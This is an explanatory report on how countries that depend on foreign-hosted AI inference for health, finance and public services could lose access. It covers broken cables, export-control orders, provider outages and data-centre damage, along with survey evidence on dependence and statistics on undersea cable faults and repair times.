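# What happens when a society that relies on foreign AI loses access to it

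## How a request reaches a foreign AI model, and how it can be stopped

Many countries run part of their health care, banking and public administration on artificial intelligence models hosted on computers in another country, or on domestic computers that a foreign company controls. These services rely on inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. Training, which builds the model and costs far more, is already finished by then. Foreign inference is inference on computers that are abroad or under the legal control of another state. Severance is the total or partial loss of access to foreign inference, from any cause.

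*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable AI models. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost everyone else reaches them through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Losing access is most worrying for essential services, such as hospitals, payments, power and emergency calls, because interrupting them quickly harms people or the economy. There is no record of an AI-dependent country losing all its foreign-hosted models at once, so the evidence comes from smaller failures at single points along the path a request takes.

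### One request, there and back

A hospital in England might use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, these products record speech, transcribe it and summarise the transcript. They may also attach clinical codes, write referral letters and fill in the health record. Omi Health, which makes a scribe called Omi Scribe Cloud, stores and processes British customers' content in a Microsoft Azure data centre region in Sweden, according to its *UK Privacy Addendum*. The company plans to offer hosting in Britain.

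The request starts on a phone or computer that the hospital owns and that is subject to British law. The device encrypts the audio and sends it through the hospital's network to an internet provider that British regulators supervise. The audio needs little bandwidth. For Dragon Copilot, a competing product, Microsoft asks for only 64 kilobits per second, but it also asks for a delay under 500 milliseconds, and preferably under 200.

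The provider carries the request to the coast and into a landing station, the building where an undersea cable joins the land network. A telecoms company usually owns the station, which is subject to the law of the country it stands in. The cable itself may belong to a consortium of operators or to a large technology company. Each coastal state's law governs the stretch of cable in its own waters. Farther out, ships are mainly subject to the law of the state whose flag they fly. Britain has fibre through the Channel Tunnel, but most of its traffic to the continent goes through undersea cables. Worldwide, these cables carry about 99 per cent of internet traffic, according to *Submarine cable resilience*, a briefing by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Routers along the way pick the cable automatically, without input from the doctor or the hospital.

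The request arrives at the API in Sweden. Before any model runs, the service checks who is asking, whether the account is in good standing and whether it may use the requested model. An order to refuse access takes effect at this check, even if every cable and computer still works.

If the check succeeds, inference begins. A speech model produces the transcript. A language model then breaks the transcript and the doctor's template into small pieces of text and computes which piece should come next. It adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the note is complete. Each repetition uses the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, which the service holds in the memory of specialised chips. Developers keep the weights of most commercial frontier models to themselves, but anyone may download those of an open-weight model.

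The draft returns by the same kind of path, not necessarily the same cable, and the doctor corrects and approves it.

Four countries have some power over this exchange. British data protection law covers the patient's data wherever it goes. Sweden governs the building and its electricity supply. The vendor is Dutch, according to Omi Health's *Sub‑processors* (2026), and the cloud belongs to an American company. Moving the computers to Britain would remove some of this foreign power but not all of it. Microsoft stores the Dragon Copilot data of British customers in Britain, but the company is still subject to American law. The service therefore counts as foreign inference even if no request leaves the country.

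### Four kinds of severance

The path can fail in four ways, and each calls for a different defence.

| Kind of severance | Do other routes help? | Does another supplier help? | Is warning likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken link | Yes, if they avoid the break | Only one reachable without the broken link | Rarely |
| Order refusing access | No | Yes, if the order does not cover it | Little or none |
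| Provider's withdrawal or outage | No | Yes | For a planned withdrawal, not for an outage |
| Damage to the data centre | Only if they lead to another site with the same model | Yes, if its computers are elsewhere | Little, outside open conflict |

**A broken link.** Most cable damage comes from fishing and anchoring, followed by earthquakes, underwater landslides and tsunamis, according to the ITU. When a cable fails, routers shift traffic to the remaining paths, often without anyone noticing. This works only if those paths are physically separate and have spare capacity. One flood can disable three cables that come ashore at the same landing station, even if a contract lists them as separate routes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent routes or suppliers. A second AI supplier likewise doesn't help if its data centre lies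 beyond the same break.

Satellites can partly make up for a broken link. A geostationary satellite orbits some 36,000 kilometres up, so a request and its reply need almost 480 milliseconds to travel, even before equipment adds delay. That uses up nearly all of Microsoft's 500-millisecond limit. Satellites in low orbit are much quicker, but a whole country would have to share their capacity. A broken link also cuts off much besides AI, including foreign email, payments and software, so it is hard to separate the effects of losing the model from the effects of losing everything else.

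A government order can block access even when the internet works normally, because a check at the API refuses the request. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the American authority for such orders comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Until recently, the United States did not generally treat a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers as an export. An order in June 2026 went beyond that practice and led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models for all users.

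Rerouting traffic does not get around an order to cut off access, because the provider refuses requests based on the account. Buying the same model through another cloud company also fails, because the legal duty falls on the model's supplier and access ends on every platform at once. Individuals may still get access, since providers find it hard to enforce nationality rules account by account, but a hospital can hardly rely on that.

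Switching to another developer's model helps if the order doesn't cover that developer. If the order covers a whole class of models, the buyer needs a supplier under a different government, which at the frontier mostly means China. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has controls of its own and could withhold future models. They conclude that a government can withdraw a hosted model at any time without notice, and that the contract usually provides no remedy. A public dispute between two governments might suggest that a withdrawal is coming, but not when.

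**A provider's withdrawal or outage.** A company may retire a model, leave a market, fail financially or release a faulty software update. Woodward and Rogoyski regard the leading laboratories as commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They think a buyer would probably take over a failed laboratory, with changes to its costs and pace of development, so a worse or more expensive service looks more likely than a shutdown. The laboratories also earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States, which gives them a strong reason to keep those customers.

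A second supplier is most useful in this kind of cutoff, but the hospital has to prepare for the switch. NHS England expects a hospital to complete a safety case and a hazard log for the AI scribe it adopts, and a replacement chosen on the day of the outage would have neither. The two scribe companies may also rent the same model from the same developer, in which case losing access to that model would disable both scribes.

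**Damage to the data centre.** Fire, flood, loss of power or a military strike can stop the computers. The provider may then move the work to another site, which is easier for AI inference than for training. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) gives inference a qualitative portability rating of medium and training a rating of low, because training needs thousands of chips working in lockstep, whereas a provider can copy an inference service to several sites.

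Stark and Wilkie (2026), in *Sovereign 2.0*, are more cautious about such moves. Customers concentrate in a few preferred regions, and designers usually plan for the loss of one site within a region, not for a problem across the whole region. Someone must also have the authority to reroute traffic, relax the rules on where data may go and start up capacity elsewhere, and these decisions are slow unless they have been made in advance. Displaced customers also compete for the same scarce chips at the surviving sites, all at the same time.

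Stark and Wilkie list similar threats, including physical disruption, foreign legal compulsion, and the failure of outside suppliers or control functions. Their remaining category, the gradual weakening of encryption, threatens trust in a service more than access to it.

### Why a model hosted at home can still fail

The obvious defence is to run the model inside the country. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between depending on a foreign-operated service and having weights that can be run under national control. An order can stop future downloads, but it cannot easily stop a hospital from using a copy already on its own disks.

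Anyone who has a copy of a model still needs hardware to run it. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), data centres in most countries lack the chips for advanced inference. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio can run small, compressed models on an ordinary computer without the cloud. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of chip memory at one byte per parameter.

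Even with the weights and the chips at home, the service around the model may depend on systems abroad. Cloud companies separate the part of a service that does the work, the data plane, from the part that administers it, the control plane. Amazon Web Services' (AWS's) *Control planes and data planes* compares the split to a router, where the data plane moves the packets and the control plane creates and distributes the rules for moving them. Control-plane actions include launching a new server, changing a password and altering the outside sign-in provider. AWS's *Appendix A* lists the last two under its identity service.

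The two planes can be in different countries. BTW Media, a trade publication, reports that Amazon keeps the control planes for identity, account management and several other functions in a single region, often the one in northern Virginia. A server already running in London can keep working when the system for replacing it is unreachable. This is a sensible design for short faults. AWS advises customers to build for what it calls static stability, which means that everything needed in an emergency is already running and nobody has to change anything while a dependency is down, so a failover plan that begins with starting new servers does not meet the standard.

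Login is the most immediate weakness. AWS requires its identity service to approve every operation, and it distributes the approval system across its regions. But in regions that customers must switch on themselves, AWS sends requests made to its global sign-in token address to Virginia, unless the customer has set up the regional address instead. A local service still using the global address would be unable to get new credentials if the transatlantic link failed. For Dragon Copilot, Microsoft tells hospitals in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain to let the same sign-in address through their firewalls. The computers behind that address may well be local, but the address doesn't show this, so a hospital should ask Microsoft where they are.

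Licences fail more slowly. Some software periodically checks with its maker that the customer has paid, and stops working if it can't do so within a grace period. Stark and Wilkie add that encryption keys, logs and remote technical support may also be run from abroad, even when the data never leaves the country. These dependencies matter little in an hour-long outage, but if access is cut off for weeks, sessions expire, certificates lapse, and engineers cannot get the fixes they need. Amazon's guidance covers faults in its own management systems, so it doesn't show how a region would fare after weeks of isolation or an order to close the customer's account.

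Stark and Wilkie require that no single provider, jurisdiction or support chain can determine the outcome during a crisis, but they do not ask for complete self-sufficiency. For a local model, their requirement means local logins, locally held keys, a licence that works offline and staff who can repair the system themselves.

### Three degrees of dependence

The harm from losing access depends on what people can do without the model, so it is useful to ask what the staff would do in the first hour.

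At the lowest degree, *AI assists a person*. The doctor could write the note and still does now and then. NHS England tells users to review and approve everything an AI scribe produces. Its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises organisations to make sure that staff are prepared to write their own summaries when the tool is unavailable. It gives this advice because patients may object to the recording, but the same preparation would help if a cable broke. Losing access at this degree makes the work slower. Dragon Copilot's mobile version can record offline, so the audio survives, although the draft has to wait.

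At the middle degree, *AI is built into the workflow*, and other systems depend on the model's output. NHS England treats integration with the electronic patient record as essential. Integration prevents notes from landing in the wrong file and removes error-prone copying. The scribe may also supply clinical codes and suggest referrals. When it stops, the doctor can still write notes, but somebody has to enter the codes by hand, and appointment lists planned around quick notes become too long. NHS England lists system unavailability among the technical risks a hospital should assess before adoption. People can take over, provided somebody has kept the paper forms and manual procedures up to date.

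At the highest degree, *no staffed alternative remains*. A benefits office would be in this position if a model answered its telephone line and its call handlers had left. Recruiting and training replacements takes months, so the service would return only when the office had a working model again.

The degree of dependence on an AI product is determined by how a workplace uses it. One clinic may use an AI scribe as a convenience, while another with the same software has cut its typists and lengthened its patient lists. Dependence can also grow without anyone deciding that it should, as experienced staff retire and new staff never learn the manual procedure.

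## Surveys: how far essential services depend on foreign AI

The total harm from severance depends on how many workplaces rely on foreign AI, and how heavily. Most surveys record only whether an organisation uses AI at all. A bank that trained its own fraud detector and runs it on its own servers would count as a user, as would a bank that handles complaints with an American language model, but severance would stop only the complaints service.

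### What British financial firms reported

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives detailed figures for finance. The Bank carried out this survey, the fourth in a series, with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published it on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies replied. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks and not only to answer questions.

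Among the firms that replied, 86% used AI, compared with 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the share of these firms' AI systems that came from outside suppliers also rose, from 17% in 2022 to 39%. The share was 53% among systems that firms rated as highly material, roughly those that matter most to the business.

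| Share | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | About 7% |
| Highly material systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

The share of highly material systems fell from 16% to 7% even though their number rose, because firms added minor systems much faster. For this to happen, the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. The number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must also have grown by about half or more, although some of that growth may come from the change in respondents.

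Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten systems or fewer. A small insurer that buys its only AI system from abroad barely affects the percentages, but losing that system could harm its customers as much as any other firm's.

Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, but only 24% claimed it of their third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Such a firm may not know which model its vendor uses or where the inference takes place, and without knowing both it cannot tell whether a given cable fault or government order would affect it.

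Today 40% of the firms rate their dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years. These figures are opinions about risk, though they come from the people who sign the contracts.

### How much of this AI is foreign

The reported shares do not separate foreign suppliers from other outside suppliers. Two other figures suggest that American companies control much of the computing. DIGIT reports that the three largest cloud and computing suppliers account for 79% of the relationships that firms listed. In the British cloud market as a whole, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together have almost 80% of use and Google comes third, according to Computer Weekly. Both figures cover all rented computing, including customer databases as well as AI models.

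Older AI is less exposed to a loss of foreign access than generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Banks have used machine learning for years to score loans, spot fraud and forecast demand for cash. These models are small enough to run on a firm's own computers, and many do. Firms usually use the most capable generative models through an API.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of AI uses. DIGIT reports that generative AI made up 56% of all AI systems in the 2026 survey. The two categories differ somewhat, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

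The third-party share in the 2026 figures may understate how much firms depend on other companies' models. Generative systems made up 56% of the total, but outside suppliers accounted for only 39%. Even if every system from an outside supplier was generative, the remaining 17%, about three in ten generative systems, were ones that firms did not class as third-party. Few financial firms train large generative models themselves, so most of these systems are probably in-house software built around another company's model. Those that run an open-weight model on the firm's own computers would keep working if foreign access were cut off, but those that call a foreign API would stop, even though the firm had reported them as its own.

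The same arithmetic gives no minimum for generative AI from outside suppliers, because the two shares add up to only 95% and the two groups need not overlap. A firm's third-party systems could all be older fraud and credit tools. The true share of financial AI that relies on foreign inference could therefore be well above or well below 39%.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found limited reliance on generative AI. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) concluded that financial institutions were adopting it cautiously and that its use in critical functions appeared limited so far. This can be consistent with the latest British figures, which came a year later. The 53% of highly material British systems that come from outside suppliers may include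 many older tools, and AI adoption can change a lot in a year.

### Where finance stands on the scale of dependence

The questions about agents give the best indication of how much work firms have handed over. DIGIT reports these results for the firms that completed the full questionnaire:

- 80% had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to do so within a year.
- 80% used agents to support people's decisions.
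- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within rules set in advance.
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions but otherwise worked alone.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

Decision support mostly involves the lowest degree of dependence, where AI assists a person. Agents that carry out actions by rule are closer to the middle degree, where AI is built into the workflow, because other systems and staff wait for their output. The third degree, where no staffed alternative remains, looks rare in the most sensitive work. No more than 9% of firms used or planned to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, with 16% of firms using them and 34% either using or planning to use them.

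An AI agent's autonomy is only a rough guide to how much a firm depends on it. A bank may require a person to approve every letter an agent drafts, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to draft them, the approver cannot replace them when the agent stops. Another firm's agent may be fully autonomous but do a minor job that nobody would miss for a month. To measure a firm's dependence, a survey would have to ask how many trained staff remain and when they last did the work by hand.

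The effect of losing access also depends on which work uses the most AI. Wraight reports that operations and IT made up about 31% of AI systems, up from around 22% in 2024, and that no other area made up more than 11%. A failure there might not affect customers on the first day. But these departments also repair other systems, and a team that relies on a foreign coding model would have to handle the outage without it.

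### What other countries know

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its member authorities how they track AI. It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on adoption, usually by surveying firms, but they used different definitions of AI, and some had none. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published the totals.

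Many authorities ask firms whether they use third-party AI, but only a few ask how critical it is. The Board considers criticality hard to judge from a questionnaire, because it requires understanding how the AI fits into a firm's operations and which suppliers the whole sector shares. It also warns that firms that choose to answer voluntary surveys may differ from those that don't.

A much wider survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), draws on answers from 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, these were 203 financial technology companies, 149 established financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. That is fewer than one established institution per jurisdiction on average, so the sample cannot support a figure for any one country's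 banks. Nearly a quarter of the respondents sell AI, and their view of how widely customers have adopted it cannot replace the customers' own count.

Wealthy countries with large financial sectors may have some AI computing at home, but most countries have none. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) counts only 32 countries with data centres built for AI. In the other 160 or so, almost any advanced model that a bank uses is likely to be foreign.

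### Health, public administration, energy and emergency services

The financial percentages do not cover hospitals, government departments, power companies or ambulance services, and applying them there would be guesswork. These services use different kinds of AI. A grid operator may forecast demand with a model on its own computers, while an AI scribe such as Omi Scribe Cloud needs a hosted model. They also differ in how much delay they can tolerate. An ambulance dispatcher cannot put off a call the way a bank can leave a report unfinished overnight.

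In health, NHS England's guidance on AI scribes is evidence that hospitals use them, but not of how widely. It advises hospitals to keep staff ready to write their own notes, and a hospital that does so is at the lowest degree of dependence. But the guidance contains no count of the hospitals that follow this advice, and a hospital could comply on paper and still have no junior doctor who has written a full clinic's notes unaided.

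Woodward and Rogoyski report that when Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026, government users in allied countries were among those who lost access. Some public bodies therefore depended directly on foreign frontier models, but the episode does not show how many did, or whether anyone outside government noticed the loss.

Even an exact adoption rate would be a poor measure of how much energy and emergency services depend on AI. An energy company that used a chatbot in its press office but no AI in its control room would still count as a user. The useful number is the share of control rooms that could work a full shift with the model switched off. A company can only find out whether its control room could do this by trying it.

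### The British committee's warning

The June withdrawal also changed the political debate in Britain. On 7 July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), which warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technologies, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* (2026). The school's researchers had told members of Parliament much the same the day before. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that the committee also cited later limits on access to OpenAI's newest models.

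Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the American decision had proved "that there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). She asked the government to define what sovereignty means for critical technologies, identify the main dependencies in their supply chains, and use that analysis when it invests and buys. She also criticised the government's existing framework, which sorts technologies into those Britain should own, those it should collaborate on and those it only needs access to. In her view, the government applies the framework at too high a level to guide decisions.

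The warning is a credible judgement about foreign governments, but it does not measure Britain's dependence on foreign AI. The committee began its inquiry in April 2025, more than a year before the American order. It held five public sessions, received over fifty written submissions and concentrated on health and life sciences, quantum technology and space. Its case on AI rests largely on what the United States did in June, which is good evidence that access can end but does not show how many British services would fail if it did. The committee asked the government to identify dependencies, which suggests that Parliament did not have this information.

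The government has resisted calls to list its sovereign capabilities, citing national security. Out-Law's *Tech sovereignty* quotes the committee's reply that secrecy is unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China but leaves British technology companies "in the dark". The same argument applies to a list of dependencies on foreign AI. An adversary can learn from public contracts which cloud a ministry uses, but a hospital manager cannot easily find out which other hospitals rely on the same model.

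techUK, a trade body for technology companies, takes a calmer view. Wraight quotes its argument that British financial firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", because capability, control and choice matter more. techUK represents an industry with an interest in selling that stack, though the committee does not ask Britain to build everything itself either. Both positions depend on firms knowing what they rely on. A firm has no real choice of supplier if it cannot name the one it has.

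### What firms must record about their suppliers

The European Union has the most explicit rules on this for finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for digital services, make it available to their supervisor, and identify which contracts support critical or important functions. For those contracts, firms use standard templates to record where the supplier provides the service and handles the data, by country, how easily they could replace the supplier, and what would happen if the service stopped. They must also give information about the subcontractors that underpin the service.

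If a vendor's product supports a critical function and runs on an American model, the register should therefore list the model's developer as a subcontractor. The developer will appear only if the vendor discloses it, and the register may omit it for tools that the firm does not consider critical. Because the register records contracts, a bank could complete it perfectly and still not know whether its staff can work without the service.

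DORA does not apply to hospitals, power companies or ministries. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers many of them and requires them to manage security risks in their supply chains, but does not set out a standard register like DORA's.

Britain has chosen to supervise some of the suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four companies as critical third parties, meaning that the financial system depends on their services. Wraight names them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators were due to begin oversight on 13 July 2026. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, warned that trouble at one supplier with thousands of client firms could spread through the whole financial sector.

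All four designated companies have American parents, so regulators can use this regime to test the companies' resilience to a fire or a faulty update, but not to overrule an American order. The regime also starts with cloud providers, and its list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models many vendors rent. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that a group of public and private experts was studying the risk of relying on a few outside model providers. Firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and preparing for failures.

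The Financial Stability Board's consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, proposes similar duties for firms everywhere. According to the law firm Linklaters, the draft practices for third-party AI cover transparency, supply chains, concentration and business continuity. The Board's decisions do not bind its members, so any effect depends on national regulators.

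### Dependence that no questionnaire finds

Even an honest and complete survey answer can put a system in the wrong category. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms modify a supplier's model, some report it as third-party and others as internally developed. Neither label establishes where the model runs. The examples below show how far a label can differ from a firm's actual exposure.

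| System | Likely label in a survey | Would severance stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector that a bank trained and runs itself | Internal | No |
| Fraud detector that a bank bought and runs on its own servers | Third-party | Not at first, though licence checks and updates may fail later |
| Assistant that a bank's engineers built on a foreign API | Internal or third-party, depending on the firm | Yes |
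| Customer-service software whose vendor rents a foreign model | Third-party, under the vendor's name | Yes |
| Chatbot that an employee uses on a personal account | None | Yes |

**Embedded AI** is the hardest of these to track over time. A hospital may buy appointment software that contains no AI, and the vendor may add a language model in a routine update two years later. Because the hospital signed no new contract and made no decision, nobody has a reason to correct the supplier list. The hospital can ask the vendor, but it probably won't think to ask about one old contract among hundreds.

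Surveys miss **unreported staff use** because an organisation can report only the systems it knows about. An employee can paste a spreadsheet into a personal chatbot account without asking the IT department. The organisation may discover its dependence when the chatbot stops working and a ten-minute task takes an afternoon.

A single organisation's survey answers cannot show **shared dependence** on a foreign model. For example, a bank, a hospital and a city council might each buy an assistant from a different software company, while all three companies rent the same American model. Each customer could list its vendor accurately and no name would appear twice, but an order blocking access to that model would stop all three services at once. To find the shared dependence in advance, somebody would have to combine the lists from three sectors with different regulators and trace each vendor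 back to its model.

Authorities have barely started to track this dependence. Some respondents to the Financial Stability Board's survey recommended that regulators of different sectors share their data, and several reported difficulty monitoring AI suppliers outside financial regulation. The Board also points to vertical integration, where the same company provides the model and the computers it runs on. This can undo a customer's efforts to spread its risk. For example, a bank that rents models from two competing developers through the same cloud account would lose access to both if that account were closed.

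eWeek suggests that a company looking for its weak points find out which workflows depend on a small group of providers, whether another model could take over the most important of those workflows, and how long the switch would take. Measuring the switching time requires a trial.

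## Fault statistics: how often cables break and how long repairs wait

Undersea cable faults are well documented because every repair needs a ship, and the ship's operator counts the repairs. These records help show how often the connection to a foreign model fails, while a survey can show which services would stop without it. The records cover only broken cables, not cases where a government refuses access or a provider shuts down.

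The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an association of cable owners, repair-ship operators and manufacturers, collects fault figures worldwide. Its *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* puts the total at 150 to 200 telecoms cable faults a year. That number has stayed level while the total length of cable grew from 1.0 million kilometres in 2014 to about 1.7 million in 2025, so at 200 faults a year, the rate fell from 2.0 to about 1.2 faults per 10,000 kilometres. The ICPC credits deeper burial and routes that avoid risky areas. Constable, Mauldin and Burdette (2025), in *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance*, add that owners have retired some older, fault-prone cables and now use tracking systems to warn ships that come too close. Their study, by the research firm TeleGeography and the consultancy Infra-Analytics, received funding from the SubOptic Association,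 an industry body.

### What counts as a fault

Constable and colleagues report that about half of all cable faults are shunt faults, in which the insulation is damaged but the glass fibres are not broken. Long cables contain repeaters, devices along the route that amplify the light signal, and equipment on shore sends them electricity through a metal conductor in the cable. If a trawl scrapes off the insulation, seawater reaches the conductor and current leaks away. Because the fibres are intact, the cable may go on carrying traffic for weeks.

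According to the ICPC, most cable damage causes no loss of service because traffic is rerouted, so faults are far more common than cases of a country losing its connection. But each damaged cable leaves less spare capacity for the next fault.

The sources disagree on how much of the damage comes from fishing and anchoring. The ICPC attributes 70 to 80% of it to accidental human activity. ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), a report by experts convened by the ITU and the ICPC, gives over 80% in one place and 40 to 70% in another, and does not reconcile them. Owners often cannot establish a cause, and the figures may reflect different ways of counting those cases. Once ship tracking became common, it also showed that anchors had caused many of the faults the industry used to blame on fishing.

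The ITU attributes about 15% of the world's cable faults to stow net fishing in the East China Sea. Crews there hold their nets in place with large anchors that sink up to three metres into soft mud, deeper than many buried cables.

Natural hazards cause fewer faults but can cause many at once. Earthquakes usually damage cables by setting off underwater landslides that sweep across several of them, as when an earthquake off southern Taiwan in 2006 caused 13 faults within hours. The ICPC attributes less than 1% of damage to theft, vandalism and incidents in which nobody could verify the intent, although it does not investigate causes itself.

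### How a ship repairs a cable

The ITU divides a repair into seven steps. The times below are typical ones, and a difficult repair can exceed all of them.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the fault | Engineers on shore test the fibres and the power supply | 1–3 days |
| 2. Prepare the ship | The operator assigns a ship, loads spares and applies for permits | 3–5 days, or longer if permits are slow |
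| 3. Sail to the site | The ship travels from its base port or its last job | 2–5 days, or over 10 in remote areas |
| 4. Recover the cable | The crew lifts the cable and cuts out the damaged part | Hours to several days |
| 5. Join the ends | Technicians splice in a new length | 1–3 days |
| 6. Lay and bury | An underwater robot usually buries the cable again | 1–2 days |
| 7. Test | Engineers check the signal and restore service | Under 1 day |

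To find a break, engineers send a pulse of light down the fibre and time its reflection. Shunt faults are harder to locate, especially on cables with branches, and the estimate can be off by kilometres. A good estimate saves days of searching at sea and lets the crew know which spares to load. Spares have to match the original cable, and four manufacturers make more than 95% of the world's supply. An owner who has run out of the right repeater may wait months for another.

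At the site, the crew drags a hook across the seabed or sends down a remotely operated vehicle. Most faults are in shallow water, and fewer than 5% of repairs take place below 5,000 metres. Joining the fibres is precise work, and the ship has to hold its position for 24 hours or more for each joint. Rough seas make the work unsafe. Newer cables contain more fibres, so each joint takes longer. The ITU estimates that fewer than 1,000 people in the world are fully qualified to make the standard joint, and many experienced technicians are close to retirement.

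The first three steps make up the repair commencement time, the time from a cable fault to the start of repair work. By the ITU's typical figures, they should take 6 to 13 days. Constable and colleagues cite a longer average voyage of seven to eight days, which would raise the upper end to 16. The world average was under 20 days in 2012 and over 50 in 2024, so about five weeks of the 2024 wait came from something other than the voyage and the preparations.

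### Who sends the ship

Governments normally have no repair ship to send when a cable breaks. The cable's owner calls one out under a maintenance agreement. In a cooperative zone, many owners share a group of ships and spare parts depots. Each owner pays a fixed yearly charge in proportion to the length of its cable in the zone, plus the running costs of each repair. In a private agreement, an owner negotiates its own terms with a ship operator, which carries the commercial risk. The ITU considers private agreements faster but says they provide fewer backup ships. Both types usually last five years.

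About 70 ships worldwide could repair a cable, according to the ITU, but most of them lay new cables or are no longer in active service. Only 20 to 25 work mainly on repairs. The ITU's counts by maintenance agreement add up to the equivalent of 22 full-time ships, with some ships counted as half because they are on contract for only part of the year.

| Area | Ships in cooperative zones | Ships in private agreements |
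|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia, Indian Ocean | 5.5 | 4 |
| Atlantic and northern Europe | 2.5 | 3 |
| Mediterranean | 2 | – |
| Africa | 1 | – |
| North-east Pacific | 1 | – |
| Middle East | – | 2 |
| South Pacific | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10** |

These counts come from S.B. Submarine Systems, a Chinese company that operates repair ships. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) also gives about 22 ships. Constable and colleagues count a similar 19 on dedicated maintenance contracts, plus 16 that switch between laying and repairing cables.

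Repair ships are unevenly spread. In the Yokohama zone, which covers much of East Asia, a ship can usually reach a fault within 24 to 48 hours. A fault off West Africa may wait 12 to 18 days for a ship, mostly because of the distance. Africa's one permanent repair ship is based in Cape Town, and the only maintenance ship that Constable and colleagues list for the continent was 42 years old in 2025.

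Neighbouring zones can lend each other repair ships. An arrangement among three Pacific and Indian Ocean zones typically cuts the wait by 10 to 14 days when one zone's own ships are all busy. When several cables fail at once, the ITU finds that ships often go first to the busiest or most commercially important routes. A small country whose hospitals depend on a foreign model may need a repair urgently even though its cable carries little traffic and so earns its owner little money.

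### Why the average wait passed 50 days

The ITU blames permits for the longer wait for repairs, mainly by ruling out other explanations. The number of repairs per year and the number of repair ships both stayed about the same between 2012 and 2024, so neither should have made the wait longer.

Permit requirements could plausibly delay repairs. A ship may need approval from telecoms, maritime, environmental, customs and defence authorities before it can work in a country's waters. Some countries subject foreign repair ships to cabotage laws, which reserve domestic shipping for their own vessels. Others require crew visas, tax spare parts or, in India's case, ask for a corporate bond. A few demand notice from repair ships that are only passing through, which the ITU considers inconsistent with the law of the sea. In March 2024 an African telecoms company reported that approval for repairs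 in the Red Sea could take up to eight weeks.

Countries that simplified their permit process tend to start repairs sooner. Singapore cut its approval time from a week to between three and five working days. Malaysia exempted foreign cable ships from its cabotage rules, and Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa authorise repair ships in advance. Repairs in British waters begin after about 8 days on average, but Britain also has a repair ship stationed at Portland and another across the Channel at Brest, so its permit system does not fully explain the short wait.

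The argument by elimination has weaknesses. Repair capacity can fall even if the number of ships stays constant, because older ships spend more time in dry dock, which cuts their yearly availability by 15 to 20%, and newer cables keep a ship at the site for longer. Constable and colleagues report that repair ships in Southeast Asia are often busy for more than 80 to 90% of the year and that queues form.

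A busy fleet produces long waits even before it runs out of capacity. In the simplest textbook model, one ship handles faults that arrive at random. If the ship is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait for it is

wait = average repair time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

When a single repair ship is busy 60% of the time, the wait is 1.5 times the length of a repair, and at 90% it is nine times. The wait is shorter when several ships share the work, but it still rises steeply as they approach full use. A modest loss of ship time in an already busy region could therefore add weeks to the wait.

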